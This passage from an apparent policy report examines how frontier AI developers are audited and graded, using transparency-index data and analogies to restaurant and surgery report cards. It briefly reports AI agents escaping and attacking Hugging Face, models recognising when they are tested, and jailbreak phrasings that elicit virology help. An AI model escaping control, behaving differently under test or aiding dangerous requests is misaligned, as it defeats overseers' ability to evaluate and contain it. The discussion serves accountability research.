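They describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. OpenAI's pilots seem to fall between the first two levels. Evaluators will see training data, source code and monitoring records, which is more than most outsiders get, but only for the systems and questions that OpenAI agreed to.

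The difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 matters most for selective disclosure. If a developer runs a virology test five times and publishes only the lowest score, an AAL-1 auditor might repeat the test, get a similar score by chance and find nothing wrong. An AAL-2 auditor could search the company's records for all five runs. Similarly, an auditor with access to OpenAI's monitoring records might have found its agents' earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face.

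Even AAL-4 could rule out only that a company was lying, not that it had overlooked something. An auditor at Anthropic could have confirmed that the staff were honest and still missed the break-ins that the staff hadn't noticed. To find such incidents, an auditor would have to search the records itself, as well as check the incidents that the company reports.

#### Secrets on both sides

Because models can recognise tests, Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Without it, an evaluator could honestly report a good score that misleads the public.

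Evaluators also need to keep some information private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluator's results or independence are hard to trust if the evaluator has too little privacy from the developer. A developer that can see the test questions could train its next model on them, and one that can read an evaluator's working notes could prepare a defence before the evaluator has finished.

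*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for confidential benchmarks. The term "double-blind" suggests that the evaluator wouldn't see the developer's model and the developer wouldn't see the evaluator's questions. Hiding the questions would help prevent models from being trained on them, one of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, but it wouldn't help with questions that have a wrong answer key.

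#### Showing what an outsider has confirmed

Auditors can supply the evidence that graders lack, such as outside statements about withheld test questions or rounded compute figures. An AAL-1 audit should be enough for both.

Graders should also show readers which points an auditor has confirmed. Suppose a company earns 60 points out of 100, and auditors have confirmed the facts behind 15 of them. Reporting "60, of which 15 confirmed" would be much more informative than reporting 60 alone, and would give the company a reason to let auditors check more. A rival with 50 points, 40 of them confirmed, might deserve more trust.

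The grader and the auditor should be different organisations. An auditor that also awarded grades would have to criticise the company whose permission it needs, and a grader with inside access might become too sympathetic to the people it met. A separate grader can also mark down an auditor that was vague about its methods or its access, as Staufer and colleagues did when they gave seven outside reports zero for integrity.

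### Access without evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) discusses how to make the results of evaluations useful. The think tank published it in September, when companies had just promised to let evaluators in. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and still learn little because it asked the wrong question, had too little time or used a poor test.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had some of these problems, even though it revealed far more than OpenAI had. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Longer access and better methods would both have helped.

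It is also hard to draw conclusions from tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it's very hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel of Stanford added that results vary more when evaluators test several agents working together than when they test one model. A grader should therefore base credit on what the evaluator did with its access and whether readers can see the reasoning, and give none for access alone.

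#### Cotra's case for more evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks much of the debate about verification starts in the wrong place. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. She thinks the public most needs much more concrete evidence about the risk and how companies manage it. She argues that outside investigators should work like scientists, forming hypotheses and looking for ways to test them, and should publish as much of the evidence as possible.

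She gives three reasons. Companies can copy a competitor's safety methods only if they know the details, and they mostly learn about each other's work from publications. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from faster development, could join the debate. The public could also judge the evaluators, since an overly friendly one is much easier to recognise if it has to show its evidence and methods.

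This third reason partly answers Bak-Coleman. A reader who can follow the evidence doesn't need to trust the evaluator's judgement as much, whoever funds it. Cotra claims a careful reader of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack could interpret it about as well as she can. But she concedes that readers have to trust evaluators not to lie. METR also didn't publish the prompts for the AI agents that did much of the analysis. A conflict of interest can also affect which questions an evaluator asks, and readers can't see the ones it left out.

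Brundage and colleagues put more weight on confidential checks. They argue that public transparency can't be enough, because many details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them. They are clearly right about tests for dangerous biological capabilities.

Precise claims are easier to verify than vague ones. An auditor can check today whether a company tested the version it released, how many operations it used in training, or whether it published a report on time. An auditor can do little to verify a claim like "our models pose a low risk of loss of control". Cotra's approach is better for such claims, and graders can help by refusing points for statements that nobody could check.

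But more public evidence wouldn't solve selective disclosure, because a company could publish thousands of pages about only the tests that went well. Someone with access to the company's records would still have to check what it left out, so Cotra's investigators would need much the same access as Brundage's auditors.

### What the law provides

Governments have begun to write rules for auditors, but most of these rules are still proposed or voluntary. None appears to require anyone to publish a grade.

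| Measure | What it provides | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Auditors |
| California AB 1405, as introduced in 2025 | A state register of AI auditors, with rules for their conduct | No audits of its own |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Certification of developers, with some protection in lawsuits | Private bodies that the state approves |
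| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Evaluators embedded in frontier developers | Outside evaluators |
| White House accord, September 2026 | A voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Whoever the company chooses |

The Illinois measure is the firmest because it sets a date and a schedule. But a safety framework can change several times in a year, so the auditor would have to check each year whether the company had followed each version while it was in force.

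The two California measures address problems familiar from credit ratings. A register lets the public complain about a bad auditor and lets the state exclude one. Certification under SB 813 is closer to the licensed verifiers that Freedman and Hadfield want. The legal protection it offers would encourage developers to take part, but would also give them a reason to prefer a lenient certifier, so the state would have to watch the certifiers closely.

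The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, and OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology warns of capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulators, and of "regulatory moats", rules that large companies can afford and smaller competitors can't, though a company's support for its own regulation isn't necessarily suspicious. It is still undecided who would license the evaluators and who would pay them.

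The accord has the widest immediate reach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia signed it, and OpenAI cited it when it announced its pilots. But nobody can enforce it, and its wording, "an independent external auditor or evaluator", lets a company choose someone who tests a model but never looks at the company's records. Four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) didn't sign.

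A legislature probably shouldn't award grades itself. A grade from the state would attract lawsuits and lobbying, and a government that wanted its own companies to succeed might grade them generously. It would be more useful to require auditors to publicly answer a fixed list of questions, such as which version the company tested, whether it left out any results, and which of the promises in its framework it broke. Anyone could then turn the answers into a grade using their own weights.

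## What happened to disclosures after they were graded

AI developers averaged 37 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 41 in December 2025. Much of this rise and fall had little to do with what companies chose to disclose, because the index team changed how it collected information in 2024, and changed both the questions and the list of companies in 2025.

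### Why scores rose in 2024

For the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers searched for public information on 10 developers. Six months later, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same 100 indicators and scoring rules for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* but asked developers to report on themselves. Fourteen of 19 agreed. They disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounted for much of the 21-point rise in the average score.

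Some of the new information was modest. For example, several companies clarified that they had used no human labour to create training data. But several also disclosed for the first time how many operations and what hardware they had used in training. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer got about half their points from new disclosures.

The team graded the same AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI models in both years. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta 6 and OpenAI 1. Since neither the models nor the questions had changed, these gains must have come from new disclosures, public information that the researchers had missed in 2023, or discussions with the graders. OpenAI's one-point gain suggests that asking a company for information achieves little if it doesn't want to answer.

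An older study of face recognition is a useful model for separating the effect of already having a public score from the effect of being asked for a report. Bommasani and colleagues recount that researchers tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii in 2017 and found large differences in performance between demographic groups. About a year later, the three companies had narrowed the gaps considerably. Amazon and Kairos, whose systems the researchers first tested that year, had gaps about as large as the other three had started with. This is fairly good evidence that the first test made a difference.

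The transparency index doesn't show the same pattern. Based on the published scores, the eight developers also graded in 2023 averaged 58.3 in 2024, and the six newcomers averaged 57.5. A public score a few months earlier seems to have added almost nothing to the effect of being asked for a report. The comparison isn't perfect, because the newcomers could read the 2023 questions and results before they answered. It also covers only developers willing to take part. Cohere and Inflection, both graded in 2023, declined in 2024.

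### Why scores fell in 2025

The average score fell by 17 points in 2025. The table below, calculated from the published scores, shows a smaller fall among companies graded both times.

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies graded (14, then 13) | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

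About 11 points of the 17-point drop in the average score came from the change in companies. The five developers that left the index had averaged about 63 points in 2024. The four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. None of the newcomers wrote its own report, so some of their low scores may reflect information the team couldn't find.

The number of company-written reports fell from 14 to seven. The seven companies that stopped writing them had averaged about 60 points in 2024, slightly more than the seven that continued, so bad grades don't seem to explain the drop. Some of those that stopped had left the market or changed their business.

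The average score of the seven continuing companies changed little because gains at two of them roughly offset losses at the other five. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the median fell from 56 to 41.

#### How much harder the questions became

Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. They made 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones, and the other 55 were new. Many of the new rules are stricter, but some are easier to meet. For example, a company now has to name only its five largest data sources of each kind.

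Nobody has scored the same answers under both sets of rules, so the effect of the new questions is unknown. The index team could estimate it by regrading a few 2024 reports under the 2025 rules, at least for the 36 indicators with a predecessor. This would take two graders perhaps a few days and make the trend much easier to interpret.

#### Information that companies withdrew

Some companies clearly did disclose less. Wan and colleagues compared answers to the same questions in 2024 and 2025 and found several withdrawals.

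| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 1.2 trillion tokens of training data, 6 × 10^23 operations, 570,000–760,000 kilowatt-hours | None of these figures |
| Amazon | A promise to notify customers of new versions and give them time to switch | That it doesn't publish its versioning rules for the newer model |
| Meta | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | The type of chip and total chip-hours, but not the number of chips |
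| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure as its compute provider | Nothing |

In 2024, OpenAI also described how it enforced its usage rules through human reviewers, automated detection, warnings, suspensions and bans. Its report on o3 contains much less about enforcement. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour that it trained Llama 2 to avoid, but published no such list for Llama 4. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) points out.

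Some entries in the table are not real losses. Meta's total chip-hours are more useful for estimating training compute than the number of chips alone, which doesn't show how long they ran. Mistral lost 37 points, more than any other company, partly because its flagship changed from an open-weight model to a closed one, which was a change in its product as well as in its openness.

The AI21 Labs case gives the most reason to doubt that grading has lasting effects. The company was the standout success of 2024, but the next year it gave no figures for its new model on several of the questions it had just begun to answer, which suggests that a disclosure made for a grader may cover one model and not be repeated for the next.

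### The six companies graded every year

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

Between 2023 and 2025, Meta fell from first to last among these six, OpenAI fell from second to fifth, and AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first. The six developers' average score rose from 36 points in 2023 to 54 in 2024, then fell to 43 in 2025.

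But AI21 Labs accounts for the entire net gain. The other five companies averaged 38 points in both 2023 and 2025. If the 2025 questions were harder, an unchanged score could mean that these companies had become slightly more open, but it could just as well mean that they had learned to present the same information in the form graders wanted.

#### Do large developers aim for the middle?

The five companies that ended where they began are all members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. In 2025 they scored between 31 and 46, near the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to lead. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

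The gap between the highest and lowest scores among the five narrowed from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Amazon's rise from 12 to 41 after it came last in 2023 also fits the idea that companies try to avoid low scores, but a company that starts near zero can gain a lot just by answering the questions.

The middle ranking of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in 2025 is weaker evidence than it looks that they were trying to avoid a low rank. In 2024 they came tenth to thirteenth out of 14 companies, which suggests that they weren't determined to avoid one. All four then lost points in 2025 but moved up to the middle because stronger companies left the index and weaker ones joined. Meta's score fell by almost half that year, and it came ninth out of 13, behind DeepSeek.

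A common incentive would probably also lead the five to disclose similar things. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85% of indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82%. But Meta matched each of the other four on less than 70%, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which aren't members, matched each other on 88%.

The claim that large developers have no reason to lead is more convincing. Meta had the top score in 2023, and whatever benefit that brought wasn't enough to keep it there. The three companies that led in 2025 sell mainly to businesses, whose risks depend on the models they buy. Those customers may well give them a reason to be open, which a place in an academic ranking doesn't.

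### The AI Safety Index over a year

The AI Safety Index grades safety practices as well as disclosure, and it has changed less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) is the baseline for the two later editions.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
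| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

The seven companies averaged 1.40 in summer 2025 and 1.47 in summer 2026, both between a D+ and a C-. Google DeepMind and Meta each gained about a quarter of a point, and xAI lost more than half a point. Z.ai, which the institute listed as Zhipu AI in the summer 2025 edition, rose from 0.62 to 0.88.

DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in six months and then fell by more than half. A change in the reviewers, the indicators or the evidence is a more likely cause than such large swings in the company's practices. Any of those three could just as easily explain Google DeepMind's improvement.

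The grades for separate domains are more informative than the overall scores. The table compares summer 2025 with summer 2026.

| Company | Information sharing | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- to B+ | C to B- |
| OpenAI | B to B- | C to C+ |
| Google DeepMind | B to B- | D+ to C |
| Meta | D to D+ | D+ to C- |
| xAI | C+ to D | D+ to D |

Grades for information sharing, the domain closest to disclosure, fell at four of the five companies. A change in the criteria may be part of the reason. The indicator on support for a ban on superintelligence refers to a statement from October 2025, so it can't have been in the earlier edition.

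The safety framework grades rose at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the institute's evaluators accused the same four companies of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. The higher grades are therefore poor evidence that the index made any company's commitments stronger.

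#### Answers to the survey

The AI Safety Index's clearest effect on disclosure is the information companies gave in their survey answers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that xAI disclosed in the 2025 survey that it had commissioned outside safety tests and completed them before broad internal use. xAI also said it had given outsiders access to a version without filters or training against harmful answers, and that the version it released was the one that went through the final tests. It didn't name the testers. According to Google DeepMind's entry, which draws on the survey and a technical report, the company pays its outside evaluators.

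Other answers added little. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI described the outside tests of o3 in much the same terms as it used for the transparency index, and referred readers to the model report for results.

In 2026 only five of the nine companies answered, and xAI was no longer among them. Answering was voluntary, so xAI broke no rule by stopping. Its information sharing grade then fell by more than a full letter, which suggests that the penalty was too small to matter to xAI or that xAI doesn't care about the grade.

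No graded company seems to have announced that it published something because of its grade. Mediafax's *Practicile de siguranță ale companiilor de inteligență artificială nu respectă standardele globale* reports that most didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment when the winter 2025 edition came out. xAI sent what looked like an automatic reply accusing the traditional media of lying. Scripps News' *AI safety report warns industry is 'structurally unprepared' for rising risks* (2025) quotes a more positive view from Sabina Nong of the institute, who sees companies adopting more state-of-the-art practices. She may be right, but companies also copy each other's practices when nobody grades them.

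### More about use, less about harm

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined a narrower set of disclosures and found more progress. It covers how 13 organisations document what happens after they release a model. The nonprofit reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It rated progress from 2025 to 2026 on four practices, and for each practice it rated the leaders and the rest of the field separately.

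| Practice | Leaders | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on how people use models | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and violations of usage rules | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The summary gives both "limited" and "moderate" for the rest of the field on usage information, so it's unclear how far ahead the leaders are.

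Usage was among the subjects on which companies scored lowest in the 2025 transparency index, though Wan and colleagues singled out Anthropic for publishing findings from a million conversations and an analysis of the economic tasks people give its models. Usage studies may have spread because graders ask for them, but a company could want to publish them without any grade, because they also advertise how useful its product is and help it take part in debates about jobs.

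Disclosures about harm are a better test, since reporting harm rarely helps sales. Partnership on AI finds that the public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown. They voluntarily report some security incidents and often overlook wider harms to users and society. They warn about risks to entry-level jobs but have published no research on the abuse of workers in their own supply chains.

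The review also finds that, under recent laws and voluntary commitments, companies increasingly share information privately with governments and other recipients. A grader who reads only public documents could mistake this for growing secrecy, so a company might get a lower score than in 2023 even if it now tells outsiders more.

### What companies did after outsiders found problems

The most systematic evidence on how developers respond to outsiders is about tests of their models rather than grades of their disclosures. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Its lead author, Stephen Casper, also worked on the principles for counting compute.

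| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that could be a credible safety hazard, about a model or developer that readers can identify | 211 |
| Findings that also met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Those without a specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86%) |

Casper and his co-authors used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide what could count as a credible hazard. This is sensible because a company can't easily dismiss a danger it has promised to take seriously, but it also means the study can miss dangers that no framework covers.

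Only 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%, had a qualifying response. A response qualified only if the company publicly documented a specific step it had taken, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly attributed that step to the finding.

#### Quiet fixes

Suppose a university team finds a phrasing that gets a model to help with dangerous virology. Two weeks later, the developer blocks that phrasing and mentions "safety improvements" in its release notes. Under the study's definition, this counts as no response.

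This seemingly harsh rule kept the researchers from having to guess which changes followed from which findings. Developers update their models constantly, and a fix that appears after a report may already have been in progress. But the rule also means that the 86% can't be read as the share of dangerous findings that companies ignored. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57%, and the study would still report 14%.

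Some developers have decent reasons for silence. A detailed account of a fix could help attackers get around it. Outsiders sometimes test a model before release, so a company may fix a problem before the public hears of it. The latest findings also date from August 2026, so companies had less than three months to act on them before the study came out.

None of this excuses 154 cases, because a company can usually say that it fixed a problem, and name the team that reported it, without explaining how. The Belfer Center study concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. In effect, it also measures disclosure, since it checks whether companies tell the public what they did about a known danger.

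Retesting would settle much of the uncertainty. The face recognition researchers ran their test again and saw that the gaps had narrowed, without needing an explanation from the companies. An evaluator could retest the 154 findings where the model or a successor is still available. This would show whether a problem had gone, but not what caused the change.

Governments responded little better than companies. The study found some sign that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%. Only one of those cases led to binding action.

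#### A finding is easier to act on than a grade

The 14% figure does not apply to grading. A test result usually identifies a particular fault, such as a request that gets past a filter, and engineers can try to repair it. A D in governance could have many causes, and the remedy may be a new policy, a better description of an existing one, or a decision that only the board can make.

Companies also have different incentives after tests than after grades. A company may fix a dangerous fault because it fears a lawsuit or an attack, even if nobody knows about it, but it gains nothing from answering a grader's question in private, because only a public answer counts as disclosure. So quiet responses should be common after tests but rare after grades.

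The study shows that companies seldom credit outsiders publicly, even when the outsiders have found something specific and serious. Graders shouldn't expect more credit than that, so the lack of any announcement crediting the AI Safety Index is only weak evidence that the index has no effect.

### What grading can take credit for

The most direct and best-supported effect is that companies told graders things they hadn't made public elsewhere. Besides the new information in 2024, some companies disclosed their security measures against the theft of model weights. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the US government on this subject. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about it. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures, and the index team says that some did so because of the index. The two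 groups of companies differ, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, but it's hard to think of another reason a company would put this information in a transparency report.

Some companies also set up internal procedures for responding to the index in 2024. These procedures might help later graders, or a regulator, even if the scores changed nothing.

Beyond direct answers, the evidence quickly becomes ambiguous, because several other things changed between 2023 and 2026.

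Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice at least in part scored 11.2 points higher on the 2025 transparency index than those that hadn't, but Wan and colleagues think the code was too new to have affected how much companies disclosed. The gap probably existed before the code, perhaps because companies that disclose more are also more willing to sign. The same problem affects any comparison between companies that cooperate with graders and companies that don't. The code does seem to have affected the content of Google's safety framework, to which Google added harmful manipulation after the code had listed it as a risk.

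Grading and legislation aren't fully separate causes of disclosure. The index team says that policymakers drew on the 2023 edition for the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and for a bill in the US Congress, though the team has an interest in that claim. Rishi Bommasani, who co-leads the index, also helped write the code. If a law increases disclosure, graders may deserve some of the credit, but it's difficult to say how much.

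**Competition and lawsuits** mostly push companies towards secrecy. AI has moved from research to a commercial market, and a developer that describes its training data may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Grading could therefore have helped even while scores fell, if they would have fallen further without it. The published scores cannot confirm or rule this out.

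After a series of incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to NPR. The AI Safety Index had criticised the industry's use of outside testing a year earlier, but the companies' announcements followed the break-ins of July 2026. Politicians can also apply public pressure. When Google was late with its report on Gemini 2.5, British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI.

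#### How to find out

The next few transparency scores should make it easier to separate the effect of law from the effect of grading. The EU now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the index team wrote its data indicators to match the official template. No law in the EU, California or New York requires them to publish their training compute. If scores rise for data but not for compute, the law is the likely cause. If both rise, grading or competition may be contributing.

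An experiment would be better still. Graders could write 50 new indicators, announce 25 chosen at random to companies, and keep the rest secret for a year. They would then score all 50 from public documents alone. Laws, lawsuits and incidents would affect both halves about equally, so a larger rise on the announced half would be good evidence that companies disclose more because someone is grading them. With 13 companies, this would provide 650 scores to compare and cost little more than an ordinary edition of the index.

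## Telling more information from more pages

Graders mostly award points for covering a subject, so a company can raise its score on a published rubric by writing about more subjects. The score goes up even if the added text doesn't answer questions that customers, scientists or regulators have.

### How extra text earns points

The easiest way to earn a point is to mention a subject. If an indicator only requires a developer to describe its safeguards, a sentence about "layered protections" earns as much as a list of safeguards with the share of attacks each one stopped. Stricter rules help, but companies can tailor their wording to those too. The transparency index's sample answers are fair to the companies but also show them exactly what to write. A communications team could often produce such an answer without the safety team doing anything new.

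Easy indicators can also outweigh hard ones. Suppose a domain has 20 equally weighted indicators, of which 15 are easy, such as intended uses and contact details, and five are hard, such as failed tests and training compute. A developer that satisfies all the easy indicators and none of the hard ones scores 75%. Another that satisfies all five hard indicators and seven easy ones scores 60%. The second developer ranks lower, even though it took more commercial risk and told safety graders more of what they wanted to know.

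Length can also hide bad results. At two minutes a page, a 240-page model report takes eight hours to read, and nine such reports take 72. Even people with a list of what to look for miss things, as the transparency index's researchers did. A worrying test result on page 170 can earn full marks for disclosure even though hardly anyone will see it. Time pressure probably makes this worse, because adding text is quicker than cutting it, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers write these reports on aggressive commercial schedules.

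An experiment with restaurant hygiene scores shows how much placement matters. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with Yelp and the city of San Francisco to put the scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. When the researchers added an alert only for restaurants with poor scores, purchase intentions fell by a further 9%. The alert added little information to the score, but it was much harder to overlook. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to receive a second one.

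### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence that grades improve behaviour also comes from restaurants. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and within a month the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection grades. From January 1998, inspectors gave an A for 90 points or more out of 100, a B for 80–89 and a C for 70–79. Restaurants with lower scores got a card showing the score. Cities in the county could decide whether to make display compulsory, and most did so at different times during 1998.

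Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* used every inspection from 1996 to 1998, restaurants' revenue from tax records, and hospital admissions across California.

| Estimated effect of grade cards | Compulsory display | Voluntary display |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection score | +4.4 points | +3.25 points |
| Revenue of A-grade restaurants | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Hospital admissions for food-borne illness | About −20% | About −20% |

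Before hygiene grade cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, an A was worth about $15,000 a year to an average restaurant, and revenue at C-grade restaurants fell by 1% where display was compulsory. The results for voluntary display seem encouraging for AI grading, which is mostly voluntary, though Jin and Leslie warn that restaurants in cities with voluntary display may have been preparing for it to become compulsory.

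The average inspection score rose by about 15 points in these years, more than three times the effect that Jin and Leslie attribute to the cards. About 10 of those points came from two changes in the scoring rules. Anyone who looked only at the average would have greatly overestimated the effect of grading, and readers of the transparency index's yearly averages could easily make the same mistake.

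Higher inspection scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so the claim that grading made people safer depended heavily on the hospital data. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reproduced the 20% fall in admissions but found that grading probably hadn't caused it. The original study used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. Data from 1983 to 2009 showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California in the years before grading, and that admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling when grading began.

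Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to Southern California counties that had not changed their grading, and found the same "effect" there. The original model also assumed that food-borne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling and the other rising. When they dropped this assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect of grading disappeared.

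Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, maintain that admissions fell relative to central and Northern California. They accept that the fall is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles grades may have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them, and spillovers can't explain a decline that started in 1994. The health benefit is therefore unproven. The findings on scores and revenue still stand, since Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine them.

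By 2019 nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world had adopted restaurant grading. In 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified, someone cited the finding on illness to support grading. An early, encouraging result about AI grading could spread just as easily before anyone checked it.

Inspectors may also become more lenient over time. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group founded at Harvard, notes some evidence of this and cites research by Daniel Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. His *Fudging the Nudge* covers more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions.

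### Report cards for heart surgery

Publishing ratings can also do harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients for each hospital, and later for each surgeon. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons could see signs of risk that were not in the statistics. A surgeon could therefore improve a rating by turning away the patients most likely to die.

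*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that this happened. It studied nearly 1.8 million elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery afterwards, and compared the two states with the rest of the country. Including patients who didn't have surgery was crucial, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack.

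Bypass patients in the two states became roughly 4–5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, as measured by their hospital use in the year before treatment. Heart attack patients as a whole did not become less ill. The chance of having a bypass within a year of a heart attack rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and all of the increase was among healthier patients. The rate at which sicker patients were readmitted with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, on a base of 9.4%. Hospital spending rose by about 4%.

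Earlier studies that found large improvements in New York looked only at patients who had surgery. If surgeons avoid the sickest patients, death rates after surgery can fall even while patients as a group do worse. Dranove and colleagues also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier patients.

The report cards did some good. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have suited them better. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the harm outweighed the good "at least in the short run", and their data end too early to show whether hospitals later improved.

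AI developers choose their tests, as surgeons choose their patients. A developer graded on its results could avoid tests that might make its model look dangerous, and one graded on documentation could choose tests that are easy to document. McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that companies have sometimes tried several versions of a model to get a better benchmark score, and they worry that similar practices could spread to safety tests. Graders should ask about every test a developer planned or ran, just as Dranove and colleagues followed every heart attack patient. A grader who sees only the published tests could record steady improvement while the developer stops running the most revealing tests.

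### When disclosure changes decisions

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes disclosure that has effects from disclosure that is effective. If shoppers use nutrition labels to buy cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have had an effect, but they haven't reduced heart disease. A disclosure is effective only if people notice the information and act on it, and the company notices what they did and responds in a way that serves the policy's purpose.

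Fung and colleagues studied eight American disclosure policies and concluded that the disclosed information must become part of people's ordinary decisions. It has to help them with something they care about, reach them at the right time and place, and be easy to understand. The company has to care about their reaction, detect it and understand what caused it.

Labels on hazardous substances at work had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to choose from. Disclosure of toxic pollution worked better, and manufacturers reduced their overall releases of harmful chemicals. But some changed only their estimates, and others may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were perhaps more toxic. An AI developer could similarly change only the wording of its framework, or move risky work to a model that no grader covers.

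Their main example of success was the Los Angeles restaurant grades, including the disputed fall in illness. The dispute weakens their case but doesn't refute it, because they also draw on policies as different as nutrition labels and company accounts. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) extended the work to 18 policies and found that disclosure systems are more likely to weaken than improve. Those that grew stronger had organised groups of users, benefited at least some of the disclosing companies, and were easy to understand.

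AI developers meet some of these conditions much better than others.

| Condition | Restaurants | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
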